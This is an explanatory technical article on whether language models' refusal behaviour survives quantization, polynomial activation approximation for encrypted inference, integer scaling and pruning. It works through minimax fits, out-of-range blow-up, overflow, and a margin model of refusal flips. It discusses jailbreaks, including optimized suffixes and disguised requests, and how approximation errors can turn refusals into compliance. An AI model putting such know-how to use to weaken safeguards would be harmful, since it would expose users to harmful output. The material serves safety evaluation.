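# Whether safety behaviour survives polynomial and low-precision approximation of neural networks

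## Four ways to approximate a network, and the behaviour at stake

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, that are set during training. Chat models such as Llama and Qwen are networks with billions of weights, trained to answer questions but refuse harmful ones. However, a deployed network often computes a slightly different function from the one its developers tested. To save memory or make it compatible with encryption, someone may have rounded its numbers, replaced some of its internal functions with simpler ones, or deleted some of its weights.

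An approximation is any change of this sort, which makes a network compute a slightly different function. The original is the full-precision model, which usually stores each number in 16 bits. A build is one approximated copy, made by one method with one set of settings. Engineers choose approximations so that a build does ordinary work about as well as its original. The build may still refuse different requests, have less trustworthy confidence, or cope poorly with strange inputs.

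### The four approximations

A network computes in layers. *SoK* (Podschwadt, Takabi and Hu, 2021), a survey of neural networks that run on encrypted data, describes the typical layer as a weighted sum of the inputs followed by a non-linear activation function. Without the non-linear step, the network could learn only linear functions. For example, a unit with inputs 2, 2 and 4 and weights 0.70, −0.26 and 0.03 has a weighted sum of 1.40 − 0.52 + 0.12 = 1.00. Many language models then apply GELU, a smooth curve that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones to nearly zero. GELU turns 1.00 into 0.84, which the unit passes to the next layer. The values passed between layers are called activations, which are easy to confuse with the activation function that produces them.

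**Polynomials.** Private inference means running a model on a user's input without the server seeing that input. One route is homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data that stay encrypted throughout. The other is multi-party computation, in which several computers work on fragments that reveal nothing separately. The encryption scheme most used for neural networks is CKKS, and on encrypted numbers it offers only addition, multiplication and rotation of the order of the values. Weighted sums need nothing more, but GELU does, so engineers replace it with a polynomial. *MPCFormer* (2022), a system for multi-party computation, uses

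$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) \approx 0.125x^2 + 0.25x + 0.5.$$

For the unit above, this quadratic gives 0.875, close to GELU's 0.84, but at zero it gives 0.5 where GELU gives 0. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) notes that the quadratic causes a significant loss of accuracy. *MPCFormer* reduces this loss by distillation, which retrains the altered network to imitate the original.

Later systems follow the curve more closely, but only over a chosen interval, called the fitted range. *EncFormer* (2026) uses a fourth-degree polynomial between −2.7 and 2.7, and returns 0 below that range and x above it. *MOAI* (2026) computes GELU from the tanh function, which it approximates with a polynomial of degree 23 between −20 and 10. A wider range requires a polynomial of higher degree, which is slower to evaluate under encryption, so designers have an incentive to keep the range narrow.

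Engineers usually find the range by running the original network on sample inputs and recording how large its internal values get. Researchers call these samples calibration data, but "range-setting data" avoids confusion with the calibration of a model's confidence. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that runs Llama 3 on encrypted prompts. To set its ranges, they multiplied the extremes they observed for each function in each layer by 1.2. They state that measurements on a sample cannot guarantee that every later input stays inside the range. Their system needs 366 seconds on one high-end graphics processor to process a prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so encrypted chat is still far from everyday use.

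**Rounding to a few bits.** Quantization stores or computes numbers with few bits, and it is by a wide margin the most common approximation. Four bits can distinguish sixteen values. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, explains how one simple 4-bit format spends them: it takes 32 weights at a time, stores each as an integer q between −8 and 7, and keeps one scale s for the whole block, so that

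$$q = \mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,q,$$

where ŵ is the weight the build will actually use. With s = 0.1, the weights 0.70, −0.26 and 0.03 become the integers 7, −3 and 0, and come back as 0.70, −0.30 and 0. The weighted sum falls from 1.00 to 0.80 and the output from 0.84 to 0.63. Because the largest weight in the block determines the scale, one unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its neighbours. Each additional bit cuts the expected squared error to about a quarter.

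What gets rounded matters as much as how finely it is rounded, and *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025) distinguishes three cases. Weight-only quantization leaves the activations at their usual precision and mainly saves memory. Weight-and-activation quantization rounds both, so that the processor can multiply low-precision numbers directly; W8A8 means 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Cache quantization compresses the attention cache (or KV cache), which stores a chat model's intermediate results for the text so far and grows with the length of the conversation. The rounding error in a weight is the same for every prompt, but the error in an activation depends on the prompt. If a build fixes its activation scales in advance, it has a fitted range, as a polynomial does.

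The names GPTQ, AWQ, GGUF and "8-bit" recur throughout the literature. GPTQ rounds weights to about 3 or 4 bits, using a second-order estimate of the damage each rounding does. AWQ also rounds only weights, but first uses the activations to identify the most important weights and rescales them. *Budget-Aware Compression Pipeline for Single-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) treats both as standard ways of keeping accuracy at 4 bits. GGUF is a file format rather than a method. It belongs to llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, and typically holds weights of 2 to 8 bits. "8-bit" most often refers to LLM.int8() or SmoothQuant. As *Multi-Scale Dequant* (2026) describes them, LLM.int8() handles the few very large activations separately at higher precision, while SmoothQuant shifts the difficulty of rounding from the activations to the weights.

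**Scaling to integers.** Some cryptographic systems work only with whole numbers, including several homomorphic encryption schemes and many systems that produce a proof of inference, a certificate that a particular model computed a particular output. The engineer multiplies every decimal by a scaling factor and rounds. With a factor of 16, the three weights become 11, −4 and 0, and the weighted sum becomes 22 − 8 + 0 = 14, which stands for 14/16 = 0.875 instead of 1.00. For the activation function, the system looks up 14 in a precomputed table and finds 11, which stands for 0.69. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for language models, replaces the model in this way with an integer function that uses tables for the non-linear steps. In *Certified but Private* (2026), the numbers in a layer typically share one scaling factor, and separate proofs can establish that values lie within permitted limits.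 Designers must respect such limits because products of scaled numbers grow quickly, and Podschwadt and colleagues describe the care needed to keep them from overflowing the available space.

The last approximation, **pruning**, removes weights. The simplest form ranks the weights by importance and sets the lowest-ranked to zero. Dropping the 0.03 from the example gives a sum of 0.88 and an output of 0.71. Structured pruning removes whole units or layers, which saves more computing time because the remaining network is smaller and still regular. Activation sparsification, a related method, sets small activations to zero while the network runs, so the values removed differ from prompt to prompt.

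### Who makes the copies, and why

The main motive for quantization is to save memory. Kurt notes that a model with 8 to 70 billion weights needs tens to hundreds of gigabytes at 16 bits, which is too much for ordinary machines. Most people who use llama.cpp therefore run quantized files. Large providers have the same problem at a different scale. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes the software that Alibaba uses to serve language models. The paper calls quantization indispensable, and the software applies it to both the weights and the attention cache.

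Someone other than the developer often makes the build. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Among the most popular models, quantized ones rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

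Such conversions may reach users before anyone has checked that they work. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) examined llama.cpp files in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, and found no record of a functional test. Of 305 files for models that can write code, seven solved at most six of 164 programming tasks, although less compressed versions of the same models worked. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got exactly the same numbers, so the fault lay in the conversion recipe itself and not in how it had been carried out.

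People who use a model over the internet cannot inspect its file. *AgentProv* (2026) points out that a paid service may run a quantized variant of the model it advertises. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, found widespread differences between its own service and others offering the same model. Many of the first complaints turned out to come from wrong sampling settings, so not every difference is due to approximation. Official releases do not always use 16-bit weights either. Kimi K3 ships with 4-bit weights, and *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* is a third party's conversion of those weights into a different 4-bit form, so it approximates a model that was already compressed.

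### Refusal, calibration and out-of-range inputs

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that declined everything would score perfectly, so researchers also count needless refusals, where a model turns down a harmless request that only sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, plain or disguised, that a model fulfils according to a judge. Disguised requests, called jailbreaks, may hide the request in a story or a word puzzle, or append a string of symbols that an optimization program has found to weaken refusal. The two rates need not add up to 100%, since a gibberish reply neither refuses nor fulfils the request.

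A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

An out-of-range input drives some value inside the network outside the range over which the polynomial or table was fitted. Outside that range, the approximation may not resemble the function it replaced, and a polynomial's error can grow very fast. The input can still look ordinary to the user, who never sees the internal values.

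### How researchers score a reply

The method used to judge whether a reply is a refusal can change the result more than the approximation does. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on provoking harmful output. About half used a classifier, a smaller model trained to label replies, and nearly as many used a general chat model with written instructions for judging. Eighteen per cent searched for set phrases such as "I'm sorry", 17% used human labels, and many papers used more than one method.

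Phrase matching takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it misses refusals that are worded unexpectedly. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked it against human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. Of the replies it flagged as refusals, 93% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones. It did better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where it matched the human consensus on 90.0% of replies, compared with 96.3% for a classifier. The human annotators agreed with one another on only 89.7% to 95.3% of replies, which limits how exact any refusal rate can be.

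Phrase matching has a worse defect when it is used on approximated models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* that a reply consisting of "####" contains no refusal phrase and so counts as a successful attack. A badly damaged model may produce many such replies. Classifiers also make mistakes. In the same paper, one marked a reply as harmful because it began by promising a detailed plan, although the reply went on to explain that money laundering is illegal and to suggest a financial adviser. Zhang and colleagues labelled 120 more examples by hand and retrained the classifier on them.

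Wan and colleagues measured how far the judges diverge by giving eight of them identical replies. On 520 replies from one Llama 3 model under attack, the attack success rate was 1.9% according to one widely used classifier and 7.7% according to another, while a human annotator put it at 5.0%. The first classifier had missed fake news and fake reviews, and the second had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Some of the disagreement came from errors like these, and some from different definitions of harm, because one judge may score whether the model complied and another whether the text could hurt anyone. The threshold for success also mattered. With a judge that graded replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a 3 counted as success and 1.3% if only a 5 did. A gap of a few points between an original and its build therefore means little unless the same judge scored both with the same threshold.

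### Fidelity checks

A fidelity check is any test that a build matches its original. It may compare a polynomial with the function it replaces, or compare the scores of both models on school mathematics or programming. The most common measure is perplexity, which records how well a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of n tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big),$$

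where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Fan and colleagues checked their polynomials on eight passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and perplexity rose only from 12.67 to 12.79.

Checks like this catch a build that has stopped working, but it is less clear whether they detect changes in refusal. Kurt observes that evaluations of quantized models rely heavily on perplexity, which does not fully capture safety-relevant behaviour. The checks that vendors publish also focus on general performance. Moonshot's test suite for other providers covers image reading, competition mathematics, tool use and programming, but not harmful requests. The makers of the converted Kimi K3 report results on four task benchmarks, all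 within two standard errors of the official scores.

A recurring concern in this research is that the ordinary text used to check an approximated network differs from the prompts that test safety. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary text, and a jailbreak that ends in a string of optimized symbols looks nothing like Wikipedia. An average over ordinary passages could barely change even if the network's replies to such prompts did. The risk is greater with polynomials and fixed activation scales, because engineers often choose the fitted range using the same kind of text they later use to check the network.

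## What polynomial and integer arithmetic do inside and outside the fitted range

Engineers set the range of an approximation before any user's input arrives. Inside that range, they can calculate the maximum error. Outside it, the error depends on the kind of arithmetic and can be thousands of times larger than the value itself.

The running example is ReLU, an activation function that returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. We approximate it with a quadratic so that the arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand.

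### The best polynomial on an interval

Take a function f, an interval from a to b and a maximum degree n. The worst error of a polynomial p on that interval is

$$W(p) = \max_{a \le x \le b} |p(x) - f(x)|,$$

and the minimax polynomial is the one of degree n or lower that makes W(p) as small as possible. Woo, Ryu and Kim (2026), in *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption*, contrast this with least-squares fitting, which minimises the average error and puts no direct limit on the largest one.

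For ReLU on [−R, R], the best quadratic is

$$p(x) = \frac{x}{2} + \frac{x^2}{2R} + \frac{R}{16},$$

and its worst error is R/16. With R = 4 the error never exceeds 0.25. It reaches that size at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and its sign alternates from each point to the next. According to the equioscillation theorem, a polynomial of degree at most n is the best one exactly when its error peaks in this alternating way at n + 2 points or more. To see why, suppose a better quadratic existed. It would have to pass below p at −4, above it at −2, below it at 0, and so on, which makes four crossings, but two different quadratics cross at most twice. A quadratic needs only four alternating points and this one has five, so no cubic can beat it either.

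The Remez algorithm, published in 1934, finds such polynomials by trial and correction:

1. Pick n + 2 trial points.
2. Solve for the polynomial whose error has the same size E at all of them, with alternating signs.
3. Find where the error of that polynomial really peaks.
4. Use those peaks as the next trial points, and stop when no peak is larger than E.

For the quadratic with R = 4, a poor first guess still reaches the answer on the third pass.

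| Pass | Trial points | Polynomial | Error at trial points (E) | Largest error anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4, −1, 1, 4 | 0.4 + 0.5x + 0.1x² | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −4, −2.5, 0, 2.5 | 0.234 + 0.5x + 0.125x² | 0.234 | 0.266 |
| 3 | −4, −2, 0, 2 | 0.25 + 0.5x + 0.125x² | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best achievable error always lies between the last two columns, so the engineer knows how much a further pass could gain.

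### What happens past the edge

An input of 12 is three times the limit of the fitted range. ReLU returns 12, and the quadratic returns 6 + 18 + 0.25 = 24.25. With three such activations in a row and identity weights between them, ReLU still gives 12, but the quadratic gives 24.25, then 85.9, then about 965. The growth is so fast because three nested quadratics make a polynomial of degree eight. Weights in a real network could shrink the value between layers or enlarge it further.

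The quadratic also gives large errors for negative inputs such as −12, where it returns 12.25 and ReLU returns 0. A unit that should be off then passes on a large value. Any polynomial of even degree eventually rises at both ends or falls at both ends, while one of odd degree rises at one end and falls at the other. *Approximations of the Sigmoid Function Beyond the Approximation Domains* (Uemura, Fukushima and Kiyomoto, 2025) compared seven ways of approximating the sigmoid, another common activation function, and found that behaviour outside the range depended on whether the degree was odd or even.

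A value can also start inside the range and drift out. Applied repeatedly, the quadratic turns 4 into 4.25, then 4.63, then 5.25. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* that the range a later layer needs depends on the approximation errors of earlier layers. Engineers still often measure ranges on the original network because that is easier.

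A higher-degree polynomial is less accurate outside the fitted range. Woo and colleagues fitted a polynomial of degree 14 to ReLU on [−1, 1] and evaluated it at 1.5, where its error was about 4,090. The quadratic for the same interval has an error of 0.44 there, some nine thousand times smaller. Inside the interval, the degree-14 polynomial is about six times as accurate as the quadratic, with a worst error of about 0.01 compared with 0.0625.

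AboulAtta, Ossadnik and Ahmadi (2019), in *Stabilizing Inputs to Approximated Nonlinear Functions for Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, had already noted that low-degree fits deviate greatly outside their range. They added a step that rescales the inputs of each activation function to fit within that range. After training, the step uses the average minimum and maximum recorded during training, so an input with values more extreme than these can still fall outside the range.

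### How wide the range should be

Widening the fitted range is the obvious remedy, but it makes the polynomial less accurate inside that range. With R = 12, the quadratic's worst error rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and it occurs at 0, close to many of a network's values. Reducing the worst error to 0.25 again takes a polynomial of about degree 8.

For ReLU the relation is exact. If Eₙ(t) is the best worst-case error on [−t, t], then Woo and colleagues prove that Eₙ(t) = t·Eₙ(1). Since Eₙ(1) shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, holding the error fixed means raising the degree in step with the range. For other functions, Fan and colleagues give a degree that is always sufficient for a maximum error τ on an interval of half-width h:

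$$d \ge h\left(\frac{C_f}{\tau}\right)^{1/s},$$

where s measures how smooth the function is and C_f is a constant that also depends on its smoothness. This degree, too, grows linearly with the width. Smooth functions often need less, because their error falls exponentially as the degree rises, whereas the kink in ReLU holds it to the slow 1/n rate. That favours GELU over ReLU, although Kern and colleagues show the advantage narrowing as the range widens.

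Higher-degree polynomials need more multiplications in succession, and a CKKS ciphertext allows only a limited number before the server must refresh it by a slow procedure called bootstrapping. Fan and colleagues used lower-degree polynomials by tolerating larger errors. For SiLU, the smooth, GELU-like activation function in Llama 3, raising the permitted error from about 0.0002 to 0.02 cut the average degree from 64 to 23. Perplexity did not get worse, even when they also loosened the limits on other functions. The step that normalises the values entering each attention block still needs polynomials with an average degree of about 250, and at such degrees the error can climb very steeply outside the fitted range.

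In practice, the choice of range has been a matter of judgement. *PRISM* (2025), a system for encrypted inference, fitted its polynomials on [−7, 7] because over 99% of observed values fell within [−3, 3]. Batch normalisation had been applied to these values, which fixes their average and spread but not their extremes.

Woo and colleagues turn the choice into an optimisation problem. They treat the input to the activation function as a random variable X with probability density h, and assume that anything beyond ±t is first clipped to ±t. Then they choose the t that minimises the mean squared error:

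$$J(t) = \int_{-t}^{t}\big(f(x)-p_t(x)\big)^2 h(x)\,dx + \int_{t}^{\infty}\big(f(x)-p_t(t)\big)^2 h(x)\,dx + \int_{-\infty}^{-t}\big(f(x)-p_t(-t)\big)^2 h(x)\,dx.$$

The first integral is the error from approximating within the range, and it grows with t. The other two are the error from clipping, which shrinks as t grows. Replacing the first integral with ½Eₙ(t)² times the probability that X lies in the range makes the problem solvable. The factor of ½ is used because the error of a minimax polynomial oscillates much like a cosine, whose mean square is half its squared peak.

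For a degree-15 approximation of ReLU on normally distributed inputs with standard deviation 1, the best t is 3.2, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.0006, compared with 0.0165 for a range of ±20. Their condition gives a range of about ±2.2 standard deviations for the quadratic. The error is lowest when some inputs fall outside the range, about one in 700 for degree 15 and one in 40 for the quadratic.

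This is a sensible way to get good average accuracy, but it weights each error by how often it occurs. If one input in a million has an error of 8, that adds 0.000064 to the mean squared error, about a tenth of the total in the ReLU example, so the optimisation does little to prevent it. The best t also depends on the assumed distribution. For ReLU, it moves from 3.2 to 5.1 under a Laplace distribution, which has the same spread but more extreme values.

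Woo and colleagues also set a second, wider limit of 20 standard deviations, within which their method keeps large values under control. They chose it so that, if the values follow a Laplace distribution, the expected number exceeding the limit is 0.001 across the 1.88 billion activation-function evaluations needed to classify a standard set of test images. They tested single functions on simulated inputs and left whole networks, where each layer has its own distribution and errors accumulate, to future work.

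Language models fit these assumptions less well because, as Fan and colleagues note, their activations usually contain a few outliers far larger than the rest. In two collections of general text, WikiText-2 and C4, they found that the size exceeded by the top 1% of values was typically the same, though some layers deviated. That is reassuring for ordinary text, but the calculation doesn't limit how large activations can get when the input is a jailbreak.

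### Polynomials that imitate clipping

The formula for J(t) assumes clipping, but CKKS cannot clip, since clipping requires a comparison. Cheon, Kim and Park (2022), in *Efficient Homomorphic Evaluation on Large Intervals*, introduced domain extension polynomials to imitate it. Such a polynomial leaves small values almost unchanged and squeezes larger ones into the fitted range, after which the usual approximation applies. The version that Woo and colleagues use is a cubic, which for a range of ±t is

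$$B_t(x) = x - \frac{4}{27t^2}x^3.$$

With t = 4 this is x − x³/108. It maps 6 to 4, as clipping would, but it decreases beyond 6 and maps 12 to −4. To cover a wider range, the engineer applies stretched copies of the cubic in sequence, widest first. If each copy is 1.6 times as wide as the next, three copies cover inputs up to 16.4. The input of 12 becomes 9.56, then 6.40, then 3.97, which is very close to the 4 that clipping would give. The quadratic then returns about 4.2 instead of 24.25.

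The imitation also changes values that were already in range. The same three copies turn 3 into 2.65 before the quadratic is applied. Fewer copies, each covering a larger step, change these values less, and in tests by Woo and colleagues a step of 2.5 had a lower mean squared error than 1.6 for every function. In the running example, though, two copies with a step of 2.5 turn 12 into 1.65, so the setting with the lower average error would handle this rare input worse.

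To cover a range of ±R, Cheon and colleagues' method needs a number of operations that grows like log R, while direct minimax approximation needs at least on the order of √R multiplications. They used it for the logistic function on intervals as wide as [−7683, 7683]. The method suits functions that level off at both ends, because clipping their inputs hardly changes the outputs. *A Simple Solution for Homomorphic Evaluation on Large Intervals* (2024) notes that other functions still need further work. ReLU is one of these, because even perfect clipping at 4 changes its output for an input of 12 from 12 to 4.

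The protection also ends somewhere. Feed 40 to the three copies that cover inputs up to 16.4, and they return about −653,000.

### Softmax and the largest score

Attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, uses a function called softmax. It turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

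Exponentials grow quickly, so ordinary software first subtracts the largest score from every score, which leaves the resulting weights unchanged and makes every exponent zero or negative. Finding the largest score requires comparisons, which take a lot of computation to approximate under encryption.

The repeated-squaring method of Cho, Hanrot and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and Accurate Homomorphic Softmax Evaluation*, keeps the exponentials small in another way. It divides the scores by 2ᵏ, computes the exponentials over the resulting narrow interval, and then restores the original scale by applying this identity k times:

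$$\mathrm{softmax}(2x)_i = \frac{\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i^2}{\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}(x)_j^2}.$$

For example, scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Squaring the weights and dividing each square by their sum gives 0.88 and 0.12, the weights for scores of 2 and 0.

Fan and colleagues' system for Llama 3 still subtracts a number first, but it uses an upper bound chosen from range-setting data instead of the true maximum. Most layers have one bound for all their scores. If the bound is too high, the exponential has to cover a wider interval and needs more rounds of squaring. Most layers need two rounds, and the last needs five. If the bound is too low, the largest scores fall outside the interval.

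A low bound can also cause trouble when each round divides by a sum of squares, because the polynomial used for the inverse square root has its own fitted range. Suppose there are two rounds and the largest score exceeds the bound by 8. Dividing by 2² reduces the excess to 2. Even if the exponential polynomial stayed accurate there, the largest term would be e² times its expected limit, and its square would be e⁴ (about 55) times the corresponding limit. If the bound holds, the first sum can in theory lie anywhere between 1/n and n for n scores. Fan and colleagues fit a narrower range, which they measured and widened by a safety factor, because the full range would need a higher-degree polynomial.

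*CGF-Softmax* (2026) surveys how other systems estimate the maximum. One computes it with compute-intensive polynomial comparisons, another fixes it from training data, and two use a statistical bound on its expected value. *CGF-Softmax* itself avoids the maximum by estimating the denominator from statistics of the scores, such as their mean and variance. This adapts to each input, but it is accurate only when those statistics describe the scores well. If one of 128 scores is 10 and the rest are 0, the correct weight for the first is 0.994, but an estimate that used only the mean and variance would make it about 108.

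### Divergence, wrap-around and saturation

Polynomials diverge outside their fitted range. Integer arithmetic can fail in two other ways, depending on what the system does with a number too large to store. The table compares all three behaviours on inputs for which ReLU returns 3, 12 and 100. The second row uses the scaling factor of 16 from the earlier example and only 256 integers, to keep the numbers small.

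| Arithmetic | Input 3 | Input 12 | Input 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic fitted on [−4, 4] | 2.875 | 24.25 | 1,300.25 |
| Integers that wrap around at 256, then ReLU | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 8-bit integers clipped at 4, then ReLU | 2.99 | 4 | 4 |

Arithmetic with a finite modulus wraps around like a clock. With a modulus of 256, the available integers run from −128 to 127. If inputs are scaled by 16, the input 12 becomes 192, which exceeds 127, so the system stores 192 − 256 = −64. That stands for −4, and ReLU turns it into 0. An input of 100 comes out as 4, so the result bears no useful relation to the size of the input. Many integer schemes cannot divide, so they cannot shrink their growing products, and AboulAtta and colleagues note that making room for these products takes memory and time.

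CKKS can divide out its scaling factor, but it has the same kind of limit. It packs many numbers into one polynomial by a Fourier transform, multiplies the coefficients by a scaling factor Δ, and rounds them to integers. The product of two encrypted numbers has scale Δ². The server brings this back to Δ by dropping one factor, of about the size of Δ, from the modulus

$$Q_\ell = q_0 q_1 \cdots q_\ell .$$

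The modulus therefore shrinks as the computation proceeds. As Kern and colleagues state the condition, every coefficient of the scaled message m must satisfy

$$\|m\|_\infty < \frac{Q_\ell}{2}.$$

In the simplest case, where all the packed numbers equal v, this means Δ|v| < Q_ℓ/2. With Δ = 2⁴⁰ and a remaining modulus of 2⁶⁰, |v| must stay below 2¹⁹, or 524,288. The runaway input of 12 reached 965 after three activations. A fourth raises it to about 117,000, which still fits, but a fifth raises it to 1.7 billion, which exceeds the limit. The Fourier transform spreads every packed number over the coefficients, so one coefficient that wraps around can corrupt all the numbers in the ciphertext.

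A value slightly outside the fitted range may thus leave a wrong but readable answer, while one far outside it makes the answer unreadable. Kern and colleagues, who also searched for such inputs in small classifiers, stress that the server cannot tell the difference. The encrypted computation always returns a result, and the fault stays hidden until the user decrypts it.

**Saturation.** An 8-bit build with a maximum of 4 typically uses the integers from −127 to 127, so its scale is s = 4/127 ≈ 0.0315. For an input of 12,

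$$\frac{12}{s} = 381, \qquad q = \min(381,\,127) = 127, \qquad \hat{x} = 127\,s = 4.$$

Clipping 12 to 4 gives an error of 8, smaller than the quadratic's 12.25. The error also does not compound as the quadratic's does. With identity weights, the value is still 4 after three layers or thirty. However, clipping removes the difference between large inputs, because 12 and 100 both become 4. If a later decision depends on how strongly an internal feature is present, clipping can weaken that feature while every number in the network stays within its normal limits.

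A build can avoid clipping by choosing a new scale for each input. If the maximum is 12, the scale is 12/127 and 12 is represented exactly. But the steps between representable values become three times as large, so the largest rounding error for the other values that share the scale rises from about 0.016 to 0.047.

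## When a small error flips a decision

An approximation changes the numbers inside a network, which can change whether the model refuses a request. Suppose a chat model is about to produce the first token of its reply to a harmful request. It scores every possible token, and the top two are "I", which would open "I can't help with that", and "Sure". An approximation that shifts the scores by a few tenths makes no difference if "I" leads by 5, but it can turn the refusal into compliance if "I" leads by only 0.1.

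This lead is the margin, m. The scores are logarithmic, so a margin of 2 makes "I" about 7.4 times (e²) as likely as "Sure". m is positive when the original model refuses and negative when it complies. According to the margin theory, an approximation mostly flips decisions whose margins are small in absolute value compared with the error it adds.

### The flip formula

Suppose the approximation adds an error ε to the margin, so that the build's margin is m + ε. The simplest assumption is that ε follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, whatever the prompt. A refusal then flips when ε falls below −m, which has probability

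$$P(\varepsilon < -m) = P\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma} < -\frac{m}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The normal curve is symmetric, so a compliant reply at the same distance from a tie is equally likely to flip, and the general formula is Φ(−|m|/σ).

| Distance from a tie | 0 | 0.5σ | σ | 2σ | 3σ | 4σ |
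|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flip | 50% | 31% | 16% | 2.3% | 0.13% | 0.003% |

The share of decisions that flip therefore depends on the prompts as well as on the approximation. If 10% of the prompts in a test set have a margin of 0.5σ and the rest have 4σ, the expected share is

$$0.10 \times 0.309 + 0.90 \times 0.00003 \approx 3.1\%.$$

On a harder set, where 60% of the prompts have a margin of 0.5σ, the same approximation flips about 18.5% of decisions. Blunt requests for bomb-making instructions probably resemble the easier set, since a well-trained model refuses them by a wide margin. Jailbreaks are designed to weaken refusal, so more of them should have small margins.

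Flips in opposite directions can also cancel out in the refusal rate. Suppose the original model refuses 30% of the harder set by a narrow margin and complies with another 30% by a narrow margin. About 9.3% of all prompts then change from refusal to compliance, and 9.3% change the other way. The refusal rate stays the same, but the label churn (the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction) is 18.5%. If the narrow refusals had made up 40% and the narrow compliances 20%, the same noise would have lowered the refusal rate by about 6 points.

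*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) found that quantizing models changed about as many answers to ordinary questions from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so the changes largely cancelled out in the accuracy score. Answers with low margins were the most likely to change. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) found the same pattern in social bias. Across 50 quantized models, up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall score, and the switches depended strongly on how uncertain the model was.

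### A test on reward models

A reward model is a network that scores replies, often so that another model can learn to write better ones. It selects the higher-scoring of two replies, so the margin is the difference between their scores. σ is therefore easy to measure from how much quantization changes this difference, without looking at any flips.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, did this for reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and four 4-bit methods. In 30 combinations of model and method, 88.9% to 100% of the flips were within 2σ of a tie. Under one method, 24.9% of the smallest model's decisions were in that range, compared with 7.0% for an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, which helps explain why small models flipped more often. Accuracy could barely change despite the flips. One model scored 88.41% before quantization and 88.38%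 after, although 119 of its 2,985 decisions had changed, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

The formula was less reliable at predicting how many decisions would flip. It overestimated the number in all 30 combinations, typically by 20% to 45%, and Shewale and colleagues could not identify why. They also tested chat models that act as judges by answering "A" or "B". For one of these, the formula predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, because the judge flipped decisions 3σ to 5σ from a tie, where the formula predicts almost no flips. A chat model deciding whether to refuse is more like this judge than like a reward model, so the formula may not overestimate flips in refusals as it does for reward models.

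On familiar data, counting flips predicts the flip rate better than the formula does. A count on 200 problems predicted the rate on similar problems to within about 1.0 point on average, compared with 2.4 for the formula. But on a different test, which used wrong answers written to be persuasive, the count was off by 3.4 points and the formula by only 0.6, because the formula could use the margins of the new comparisons. A logistic curve based on the same margins transferred just as well, so the normal distribution added little.

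The normal distribution does fit closely in some models. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) covers language models that fill in several tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. With σ fitted to the data, the formula was off by an average of 0.1 percentage points for one model and 0.8 for another. About half of the near ties flipped, 47% in one model and 51% in the other.

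A few decisions flip even when the original model strongly favours one answer. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) studied models that choose between listed answers. In one model, the original gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions, and these questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the flips, depending on the build. But one 4-bit build changed the answer on 11 of the 18,125 questions where the original was at least 90% confident.

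### Do margins shrink?

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose a different account, in which quantization changes margins systematically instead of only adding noise. As Khan and Tiwari (2026) describe it in *Sirius-Tiamat*, the margin after quantization is roughly

$$m' \approx c\,m + b,$$

with c usually below 1, and a line fitted in this way predicts the flip rates of 16 language models.

Shrinkage can make the remaining noise more likely to flip a decision, although it cannot flip one by itself, because multiplying a margin by a positive number does not change its sign. If a margin shrinks from 2σ to 1.5σ, the chance of a flip rises from 2.3% to 6.7%. The offset b can flip a decision by itself if it is larger in magnitude than the margin and has the opposite sign.

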